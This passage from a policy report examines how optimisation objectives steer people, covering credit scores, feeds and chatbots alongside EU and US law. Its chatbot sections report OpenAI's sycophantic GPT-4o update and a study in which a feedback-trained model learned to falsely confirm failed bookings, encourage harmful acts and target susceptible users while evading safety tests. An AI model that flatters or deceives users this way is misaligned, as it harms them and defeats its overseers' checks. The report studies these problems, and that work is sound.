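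In its second account, from May 2, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse. It didn't say how much each change contributed, so the clicks are a likely cause but perhaps not the only one.

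Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on misuse. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

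The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem. It measured approval partly by thumbs-up clicks, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more of them, so a model could pass by flattering people.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT follows in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

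OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, take testers' impressions more seriously, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The company was also changing how it used feedback, to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That is probably a better proxy than a click, but a person can be satisfied for years with a chatbot that always takes their side.

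### An experiment with simulated users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when chatbots are trained on user ratings. Other language models simulated the users, because repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real people's reactions would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

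The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test conversations. In each round it talked to simulated users, they rated its replies, and the researchers retrained it on the best and worst conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

- When users of a therapy chatbot wanted support for something harmful, such as drug use or violence, the model learned to encourage them.
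- When a ticket-booking tool failed without the user seeing it, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

Most people would not reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated that part of the experiment with a set of users in which only 2% would. The backgrounds written for this 2% implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in these users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It still identified the susceptible users when the researchers didn't describe them as gullible.

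This kind of targeting is possible because people tell chatbots about themselves. A model trained on user approval can therefore learn what pleases each kind of person, whereas a model trained on paid raters' judgments usually has no information about the raters and can learn only what pleases them on average. A company that looked only at average ratings could easily miss the targeting. If 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 had been susceptible, that would have been 10 million people.

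The researchers tried two main fixes. They added ordinary safety data, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. That worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage people from booking at all, which is harder to notice.

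Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the problem too. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse on those tests than it had before training.

The researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so the experiment shows what training on approval can do if some real people would reward such replies, but not how many would. The models were also small, though the researchers saw similar behavior in a larger one with 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

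In the two years since the experiment, the GPT-4o update has given real-world support to its milder finding, that training on users' ratings can make a chatbot too agreeable. Nobody appears to have shown publicly that a commercial chatbot has learned to single out susceptible people.

### Does flattery make people less willing to apologize?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how often chatbots take a user's side and how this affects the user (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026). They tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did.

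One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged all of the posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

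The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a quarrel where the forum had blamed the person in their position, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The flattering version of this chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

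| Experiment | People | Effect on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | Up 2.04 points | Down 1.45 points |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | Up 1.53 points | Down 1.03 points |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | Up 1.04 points | Down 0.49 points |

The ratings ran from 1 to 7, and each figure compares people who got flattering replies with people who got critical ones. The effect on willingness to repair a relationship was smallest in the most realistic experiment, at about 10%. When participants wrote messages to the other person, 75% of those who had seen critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had seen flattering ones.

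Writing the flattering reply in a neutral tone did not reduce its influence on how people judged the quarrel. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less, but the reply affected their judgment just as much.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference could come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The ratings also measure intentions after a single conversation, not whether participants later made up with anyone. The researchers heard only one side of the real quarrels, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The experiments are good evidence that a chatbot's verdict influences what people plan to do, but they don't establish how much flattery changes people's relationships over months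 or years.

People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. A company that trained on either measure would reward flattery. Users' reactions helped OpenAI notice the flattery in the April update, but that flattery was blatant. Participants in the experiments often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", and people are unlikely to complain about a bias they mistake for good judgment.

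### A separate standard for each user

Facebook's 2018 formula gave publishers and political parties a common standard, so they could compare which posts did well. A chatbot trained on user approval tends to apply a different standard to each user, one close to that user's own opinion. If two sisters quarrel and each asks a chatbot who was right, it may tell each of them that she was.

A chatbot can also comment on what someone did last night, respond to their doubts and help them write an angry reply. Publishers had to work out what Facebook's formula rewarded before they changed their posts, but chatbot users don't need to know how the system works. The model adapts to what users like, and its answers may then change how they treat other people.

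Outsiders have more trouble observing a chatbot's influence on users than a feed's. Anyone can read a political party's public posts, but usually only the user and the company can see a chatbot's replies. If a chatbot contributes to a user's decision not to apologize to their sister, the sister may not know.

By the working test, this is steering but not yet governance, because someone who ignores the chatbot and apologizes loses nothing. A user can also switch to another chatbot, but that may not help much, since even the least sycophantic model in the study took people's side far more often than humans did.

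### Limiting flattery, limiting use

The large companies have reason to reduce flattery that embarrasses them, but less reason to remove flattery that users enjoy. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will fix this and suggest that regulators could require companies to measure sycophancy before releasing a model. Outsiders could use their measure, the share of replies that affirm what a user did, to compare companies. They tested some older models, such as GPT-4o, so newer chatbots may do better or worse.

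Many of the protections OpenAI now advertises, such as ChatGPT's parental controls and reminders to take a break, concern children and long sessions. In August 2026 the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A reminder may shorten a conversation, but it doesn't make the answers more candid. In 2025 OpenAI also promised a choice of default personalities. If these differ only in tone, Cheng and colleagues' results suggest they won't help much.

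Advertising could give companies another reason to flatter users. A subscriber pays the same fee for ten minutes a day as for two hours, so the company mainly needs them to renew. With advertising, longer conversations can also bring in more money. OpenAI says it has "disallowed advertising that targets kids", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026), but that leaves the incentive to flatter adults in place.

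In June 2026 the New York attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices* reports that the office requested information about advertising, how the company keeps users engaged, and sycophancy. Regulators seem to suspect that these are connected, but the subpoena isn't evidence that advertising has made ChatGPT more agreeable.

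### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

The subpoena was part of an investigation by a coalition of 42 states. The same coalition had written to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI the previous December, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). In what appears to be that letter, posted on the Iowa Attorney General's website, the officials call sycophantic and delusional replies "dark patterns", a term for designs that manipulate users. One of the replies they quote reassured a user with the words "that's how I know you're sane".

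On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to the Miami Herald, the complaint accuses the company of trying to increase use and subscription revenue by building ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner."

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed in separate state courts but used the same outside lawyers and much of the same text (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful, citing dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with violence and suicide. They also present ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged and dependent. A court could therefore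 rule against OpenAI for misleading people about safety without deciding whether a company may train a chatbot on user approval.

The eight states suing OpenAI want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). California sued separately in November, but *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes that case as one about AI models that acted without proper safeguards.

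OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. It also said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

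The request for industry-wide rules is reasonable because Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in every company's models. The figures on teenagers' use are less reassuring because they are averages, which don't show whether a small number of teenagers are very heavy users. Even light use may matter, since one short conversation was enough to change people's intentions in the experiments. The figures also don't cover adults.

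The states will find it harder to prove that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose than to prove that it was agreeable. OpenAI says that its written principles already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025 and that it withdrew the update within days. But it had released the update because users liked it, despite its testers' doubts. Since then, OpenAI has known that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers. If it keeps training models on those ratings, it will find it harder to call the resulting flattery an accident.

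## What European and American law has caught so far

The General Motors settlements concerned consent, and the states suing OpenAI mainly allege that it misled people about safety. Neither dispute required regulators to decide whether a hard brake should cost a driver money, or whether a company should train a chatbot on users' approval. These cases suggest the hypothesis that courts and regulators act fairly readily when a company deceives people, discriminates against them, uses their data without consent or injures them, but seldom examine what conduct the company's objective rewards.

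The main European and American rules mostly fit the hypothesis. The most important exception is a case against TikTok that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has not yet decided.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a short list of practices outright. The original bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and a company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation, in Article 5, covers an AI system only if it meets four conditions:

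1. It uses techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can cover some unintended steering because a system's effect is enough to trigger it. According to the Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the ban can apply to a system that learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it, for instance by exploiting its training on human feedback.

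Credit scores and driving scores will rarely meet the conditions. A borrower who pays on time to protect a score, or a driver who slows down because a device beeps, is responding to an incentive they know about. A feed comes closer to meeting them, but a regulator would have to show that the ranking manipulates people rather than merely offering them things they like.

Chatbots are the most likely candidates. In the experiment with simulated users, a model learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through, which is deceptive and would change what a traveler did next. Flattery is harder to classify this way. It made people less willing to apologize in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but a regulator would struggle to call a missed apology significant harm.

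A related ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation. It requires distorted behavior and significant harm, but not a hidden or deceptive technique. The guidelines' examples include a game that uses unpredictable rewards to keep children playing compulsively, and software that aims predatory loans at people in desperate financial trouble. A score app that used AI to find the borrowers most likely to take on debt they couldn't afford might break this ban.

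### When a score becomes social scoring

The AI Act also bans social scoring. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, applied only to public authorities, but the final law applies to private companies too. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behavior or personal characteristics. Such a system is illegal if the score leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to worse treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior.

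The proportionality condition requires a regulator to compare what someone did with the harm they suffered as a result, so it comes closer than most laws to examining the standard behind a score.

Under the guidelines, an insurer may charge more when telematics data shows that a customer speeds or drives unsafely, provided that the increase is proportionate to the risky behavior. Speeding is an easy case, but a surcharge for driving home from a night shift is harder to judge, because the risk may be real even though the driver has done nothing careless.

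Ordinary credit scoring is also lawful under the guidelines if it uses relevant financial information and complies with consumer law. A credit agency that judged people by unrelated personal characteristics would break the ban, as would a life insurer that set premiums using irrelevant bank spending data.

American home insurers use credit data. If an insurer did the same in the EU with an AI system, it would be a revealing test of EU law, because some customers would be treated worse in insurance based on data about their borrowing. The insurer could reply that the two settings are related because credit data predicts claims. A European regulator would then probably have to ask why it does, as American lawmakers did.

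### Credit scoring as a high-risk system

The AI Act classes many other systems that can seriously affect people's lives as high-risk, and imposes duties instead of a ban. These include AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness and AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. According to the Act's preamble, insurance is on the list because of the danger of financial exclusion and discrimination.

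Car insurance isn't on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so using a driving score to set premiums doesn't make a system high-risk. Social media feeds and general chatbots aren't on the list either. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommendation systems of the largest social networks, but the final law left them out.

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The EU postponed them through amendments now in force, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Stand-alone systems, including those for credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing, have until December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. High-risk AI inside regulated products has until August 2, 2028.

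Developers will have to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, check their data for bias, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. These duties could expose a discriminatory score, but none directly concerns the behavior a score encourages. A rule that discourages good conduct might even score better on a test of accuracy, as in Penn's example.

The Act has a provision on feedback loops in systems that keep learning after launch. The developer must limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This might apply to a lender whose model retrains on defaults that its own prices caused. But the provision is about bias, and a forecast that comes true because it caused the outcome may not look biased.

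### What a right to an explanation does

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. The person must have safeguards, which normally include being able to contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

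In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on. The case involved SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked for details, SCHUFA disclosed the score and roughly how it worked, but kept the weights secret. The court rejected the argument that credit bureaus fall outside the rules on automated decisions because they only calculate scores and lenders make the decisions. Accepting it would have left the applicant with nobody to ask, because the lender usually doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score.

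In February 2025 the court ruled on what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that had actually produced the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but a company might show how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company says the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

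Suppose the company explains that the customer would have passed with two fewer late payments. The customer can check whether the late payments happened and dispute them if they didn't. But the customer also learns what to do to pass, as with the reasons that American lenders must give when they refuse credit. This makes the standard easier to follow without requiring anyone to justify it. If the company said instead that the customer needed an older credit card, the explanation would be just as valid in law, and the customer would learn to keep old cards open.

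The right to an explanation gives people some power over the company, because secret scores are hard to challenge and an explanation may expose a factor the company can't defend. They can contest a result, but the two rulings don't let them demand that a bureau value savings as well as borrowing.

The rulings could also apply to driving scores. If an insurer relied heavily on an outside company's score to refuse a policy or set an unaffordable premium, the driver could probably demand an explanation. A small change in a discount may not be significant enough to give the driver that right. Ranking someone's feed or replying to them in a chat will rarely count as a significant decision, although the GDPR still limits how companies use their data.

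### A duty to check whether a loan is affordable

Some credit law requires lenders to do more than predict whether they will be repaid. *The Norms of Algorithmic Credit Scoring* (2021) explains that under British law, a lender must assess both its own risk and whether the borrower can afford the loan. A loan is affordable if the borrower can probably repay it without a significant adverse effect on their finances.

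The two tests can give different results. Someone who goes without heating to make every card payment is a good credit risk, but the credit may be unaffordable for them. A lender interested only in repayment would have no reason to care about the difference, so the law gives the lender a second objective. This is an exception to the hypothesis. However, the duty applies when a lender grants credit or raises a limit, so it doesn't help someone who cuts back years later to protect a credit score.

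The article argues that British law still doesn't fully protect borrowers' data and autonomy. It recommends requiring lenders to prove that using personal data makes their assessments significantly more accurate. This would limit intrusive data collection, but a lender could meet that requirement with a score that leads people into bad habits.

### The Digital Services Act and the design of feeds

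The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines, so it doesn't apply to credit bureaus or car insurers. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, the companies that run them must assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to elections, civic debate, children and mental well-being, and consider whether the design of their recommender systems adds to those risks. Article 35 requires them to take effective measures to reduce those risks.

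If Facebook made its 2018 ranking change in the EU today, the Digital Services Act (DSA) would require it to consider the effect on political debate before the launch. European political parties complained that the 2018 formula pushed them towards attacks, and those complaints would be relevant evidence. The DSA can therefore cover the incentives a feed gives to writers as well as its effects on readers. But the company writes the first assessment itself and has an interest in finding that the risk is modest.

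In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) shows how little such an assessment can reveal. TikTok acknowledged in its 2025 report that repeated recommendations on one theme could harm people even if each video followed its rules. It gave a whole category of engagement risks a single rating, which it lowered from medium-high to medium after accounting for its safeguards, partly because of the number of rule-breaking videos it had removed. That number is a poor proxy for whether the safeguards work because, as Isola points out, removals can't show whether TikTok still serves someone a fifth permitted video on the same theme.

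The DSA also requires platforms to disclose the main criteria behind their recommendations and the reasons for their relative importance. The largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling (automated analysis of someone's personal data to predict things such as their interests), but they don't have to make that version the default.

This option helps people who object to personalization, but it is weak protection against steering. A feed that profiles no one can still rank posts by their total number of comments. Publishers will keep writing for the personalized feed as long as most of their readers use it. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, people who turned off X's ranking still followed the accounts it had led them to.

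The DSA is a law about platforms, and stand-alone chatbots don't fit easily into it. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine, and a social network's duties could cover a chatbot inside it, but the DSA has no general rules for how a chatbot should answer.

### The case against TikTok

The European Commission has issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. In February it objected to features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications, saying that constantly rewarding users with new videos could push them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". In July the Commission issued findings on the protection of minors.

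On November 6 the Commission turned to how TikTok ranks videos. The more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it TikTok's "For You" feed recommends, and the Commission thinks this can trap people in "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social network's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). One official described the investigation as "addressing a business model".

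Investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as clips about what someone eats in a day. They analyzed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and obtained internal documents. They concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed are ineffective, that refreshing it helps only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

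As a remedy, they want TikTok to change its objective and base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, rather than on signals such as how long they watch. Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter gives this some support, at least for political posts, but it also suggests the change could keep users from seeing posts by people on the other political side.

Investigators didn't need the exact algorithm to test the feed. They are keeping their methods secret so that platforms can't game the tests. The secrecy also makes the tests harder for outsiders to check, but TikTok can examine the evidence and respond.

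An earlier death has added to the pressure on TikTok. Martin describes a TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 had been in a holdout group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The finding doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him, and the Commission doubts that TikTok's current safeguards work. Researchers need holdout groups to measure steering, but these groups can carry serious risks when a company is testing a safety feature.

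All three sets of findings are still preliminary. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue.

The November findings are the clearest exception to the hypothesis, because they challenge the use of viewing time to measure what people want. But the Commission still has to show that TikTok failed to assess and reduce a risk to mental health, and can't object merely because a feed rewards the wrong thing.

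### Two proposals that go further

The Commission had already applied this reasoning to children. Under its non-binding 2025 guidelines on minors, platforms should avoid using implicit engagement signals in recommendations unless doing so is in the child's best interests, as KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, explains. Platforms should rely more on surveys and on topics that children choose.

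The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would turn some of this advice into law. Press coverage focused on its minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account without a parent's permission. Article 9 would also forbid social networks and video platforms to use designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. Its examples include rewards for posting and penalties for failing to return regularly (Galissaire 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). To enforce this rule, a regulator would have to examine what conduct an app rewards. Officials told journalists that the proposal would also stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

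The KIDS Act would also cover AI companions and general chatbots, with the AI Act's supervisors overseeing them. Galissaire notes that its design duties would apply unless the company had established that a user was over 18. They would therefore also cover adults whose age the company hadn't checked.

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would cover consumers of all ages and replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. Consumer law protects people when they make a "transactional decision", such as buying something. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service also counts as one. A company could therefore treat consumers unfairly by manipulating them into staying on a feed, even if they never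 spent any money.

The proposal would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate people. Article 17 deals with features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. Companies would mainly have to let people turn them off.

According to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, the Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, compares the result to cookie banners, which leave users to protect themselves one setting at a time. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred to opt in. Those respondents are unlikely to represent the public, but the objection has force,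 because an off switch treats the problem as one of consent and leaves the company free to keep optimizing for time spent by everyone who doesn't use the switch.

The proposal would do less for drivers. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would restrict personalized prices that are likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. That rule would not help an ordinary commuter with a poor driving score.

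Neither proposal is law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on both, and the Digital Fairness Act would not apply until 12 months after it entered into force.

### American juries and the design of apps

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The First Amendment also limits the government's power to tell platforms what to show. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be protected speech, but it did not decide whether that applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior.

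Lawyers for young users have therefore sued over the apps' design rather than the posts. K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian, brought the first such case to reach a jury. She said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and she blamed compulsive use for her depression and distress about her body. TikTok and Snap, which makes Snapchat, settled before the trial began in Los Angeles in early 2026, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

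K.G.M.'s lawyers argued that features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications were negligently designed, and that the companies had failed to warn of the dangers. Meta blamed her difficult home life. YouTube said it was more like television than a social network and that she had spent little time on its short videos. The judge told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. saw.

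On March 25, 2026, the jury found both companies negligent.

| | Meta | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responsibility | 70% | 30% |
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million |

Both companies said they would appeal. The sums were tiny for them, but thousands of similar claims were pending, and lawyers on both sides had treated the trial as a guide to what those claims might be worth.

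Mark Zuckerberg testified that Meta had once set its teams goals for the time people spent in its apps, but no longer did. Such a goal could help show that a company wanted heavy use, but it was not unlawful in itself, and the jury still had to find that negligence had been a substantial factor in harming one particular person. A design that slightly worsened millions of people's habits would be much harder to challenge this way, because no single user could show a large injury.

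The day before, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties. The state had sued under its consumer protection law, accusing Meta of exposing children to sexual exploitation and misleading the public about the safety of its apps. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too. The penalty was more than 60 times the damages in Los Angeles, mainly because the state could seek a penalty for each of thousands of violations without proving what had happened to each child.

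Settlements can go further than verdicts, since companies can agree to change their products. But Commission officials said TikTok's recent settlement with Alabama "does not go as deep" into its recommendation system as their own case.

### Where the hypothesis holds

The hypothesis fits the decided cases better than the pending ones. Regulators and juries have so far acted mainly on deception, missing consent and injury, and the AI Act's coming duties add checks for discrimination. The exceptions are in credit and insurance, and in social media. Governments have long regulated products and prices in credit and insurance, so lawmakers have been willing to require affordability checks or limit which factors can affect a premium. California's rules on car insurance and other states' limits on the use of credit are further examples. The social media exceptions mostly concern children or mental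 health, and the boldest are still proposals or preliminary findings.

There are good reasons for the law to be cautious about regulating what a feed rewards. A court can more easily determine whether a company lied than decide what a feed should reward. A government that chose the objective of every feed would also have a great deal of influence over what people read, and could end up replacing a company's unaccountable standard with a political one.

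But the caution leaves a gap. When a Polish party posts more attacks because a formula rewards them, nobody has lied to the party, misused its data or injured it. The DSA is the only current law discussed here that clearly gives a regulator grounds to ask about that formula. The Commission's case against TikTok will help show how far a regulator can pursue such questions.

| Rule | Credit scores | Driving scores | Feeds | Chatbots |
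|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: manipulation ban | Unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply | Possible, if the harm is significant | Possible, if the harm is significant |
| AI Act: social scoring ban | Only if the data is unrelated or the treatment disproportionate | Only if the surcharge is disproportionate or the data unrelated | Rarely | Rarely |
| AI Act: high-risk duties | Yes, from December 2027 | Not for car insurance | No | Not for general use |
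| GDPR: automated decisions | Yes, if lenders rely heavily on the score | Possible, if the effect is significant | Rarely | Rarely |
| Digital Services Act | No | No | Yes, with the strictest duties for the largest platforms | Only as part of a platform or search engine |
| KIDS Act (proposed) | No | No | Yes, unless an age check shows the user is an adult | Yes, unless an age check shows the user is an adult |
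| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Manipulative score apps | Some harmful personalized prices | Off switch for addictive features | Off switch for some features |
| US consumer and privacy law | Refusal notices; some state limits on insurers | Consent and deception, as in the GM cases | Deception, as in New Mexico | States' suits against OpenAI pending |
| US negligence law | No comparable verdict | No comparable verdict | Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube | Private suits pending |

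## How the cases compare and what a review should check

European and American laws divide these systems by industry and by type of harm. For oversight, it is more useful to compare how each system influences people and how that influence was discovered.

| Case | Objective | Channel | Do people know the rule? | Can they leave? | Measured effect | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores | Predict missed payments | Access, incentives | Roughly | Hardly | Emails about scores cut the share of borrowers paying late by 0.7 percentage points | Academics working with a lender |
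| Driving scores | Lower claims costs | Access, incentives | Roughly | Yes, so far | About 30% fewer claims over six months of monitoring | Academics with an insurer's records |
| GM's driving data | Revenue from data sales | Access | No | Not if they didn't know they were enrolled | None | Someone who requested their file, then reporters and regulators |
| Facebook's 2018 ranking | More comments, reactions and reshares | Exposure for readers, incentives for publishers | Publishers roughly, readers hardly | Publishers only by losing their audience | One party's estimate that its negative posts rose from 50% to 80% | Publishers and parties, then Facebook's researchers |
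| Google's search results | Relevant results | Exposure | Websites partly, searchers hardly | Searchers yes, websites hardly | The top result's share of clicks falls from 43% to 24% one place lower | The European Commission; Mendler-Dünner and colleagues |
| Chatbots | User approval, among other signals | Exposure | No | Yes, but rivals flatter too | Willingness to repair a quarrel falls 0.49 points on a 7-point scale | Users and OpenAI; academics |

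Some of these effects are better established than others. The figures for credit, search and chatbots come from randomized experiments. The driving figure comes from comparing volunteers with other customers, and the Facebook figure is one party's assessment of itself.

The first of three differences that matter for oversight is whether people know the rule. Borrowers and drivers know roughly what their scores reward, so a reviewer can learn a lot by reading the advice they get. Chatbot users and searchers respond to what they see without knowing any rule, and only an experiment will show how much their behavior changes.

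The cases also differ in whether the company can check its proxy against an outcome that matters in itself. An insurer can compare driving scores with crashes. A social network that counts comments has no similar record of whether a conversation was worth having, and a chatbot company seldom learns whether the chatbot's advice worked.

The third is who is harmed. Low scores harm the drivers and borrowers who receive them. Facebook's formula put pressure on publishers and political parties, and a flattering chatbot can hurt the person its user is quarreling with, who may never have used it.

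As far as the public record shows, no routine check at any of these companies was the first to find the change in people's behavior. Ordinary AI audits might not have found it either. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits, counted 33 qualities that auditors set out to assess. The most common were technical performance, in 69% of the documents, and transparency, in 57%. Changes in users' behavior were not among the ten most common. Some auditors said they were examining a whole system but measured only the accuracy of the model inside it. *Reality Check* (2025), a position paper, argues that evaluators should also measure indirect effects, including changes in how users behave.

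### Why consent is a limited remedy

Consent would have dealt with much of the GM case, because the drivers' main complaint was that they didn't know. It works best when a person understands the rule, can refuse without losing much, and is the only one affected.

Few of the other cases meet those conditions. A night-shift worker may agree to a driving score to get the initial discount, but agreeing doesn't make a surcharge for late trips fairer. If enough safe drivers agree, refusing becomes more expensive for everyone else. A Facebook user can accept a ranked feed, but the user's acceptance doesn't help the publisher who has to write for it.

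Settings also have a practical weakness. In *Better Feeds*, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) present the advice of a Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) working group of academics and industry veterans. They note that only a small fraction of people use the controls on social media, which often seem to have little or no effect on the feed. They still want platforms to offer a choice of recommendation systems, but they expect the default to matter far more.

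So somebody besides the individual user has to examine what the system rewards. A review could go in this order:

1. Write down the objective and its proxies.
2. List what a person would do to score well.
3. Measure how much people change.
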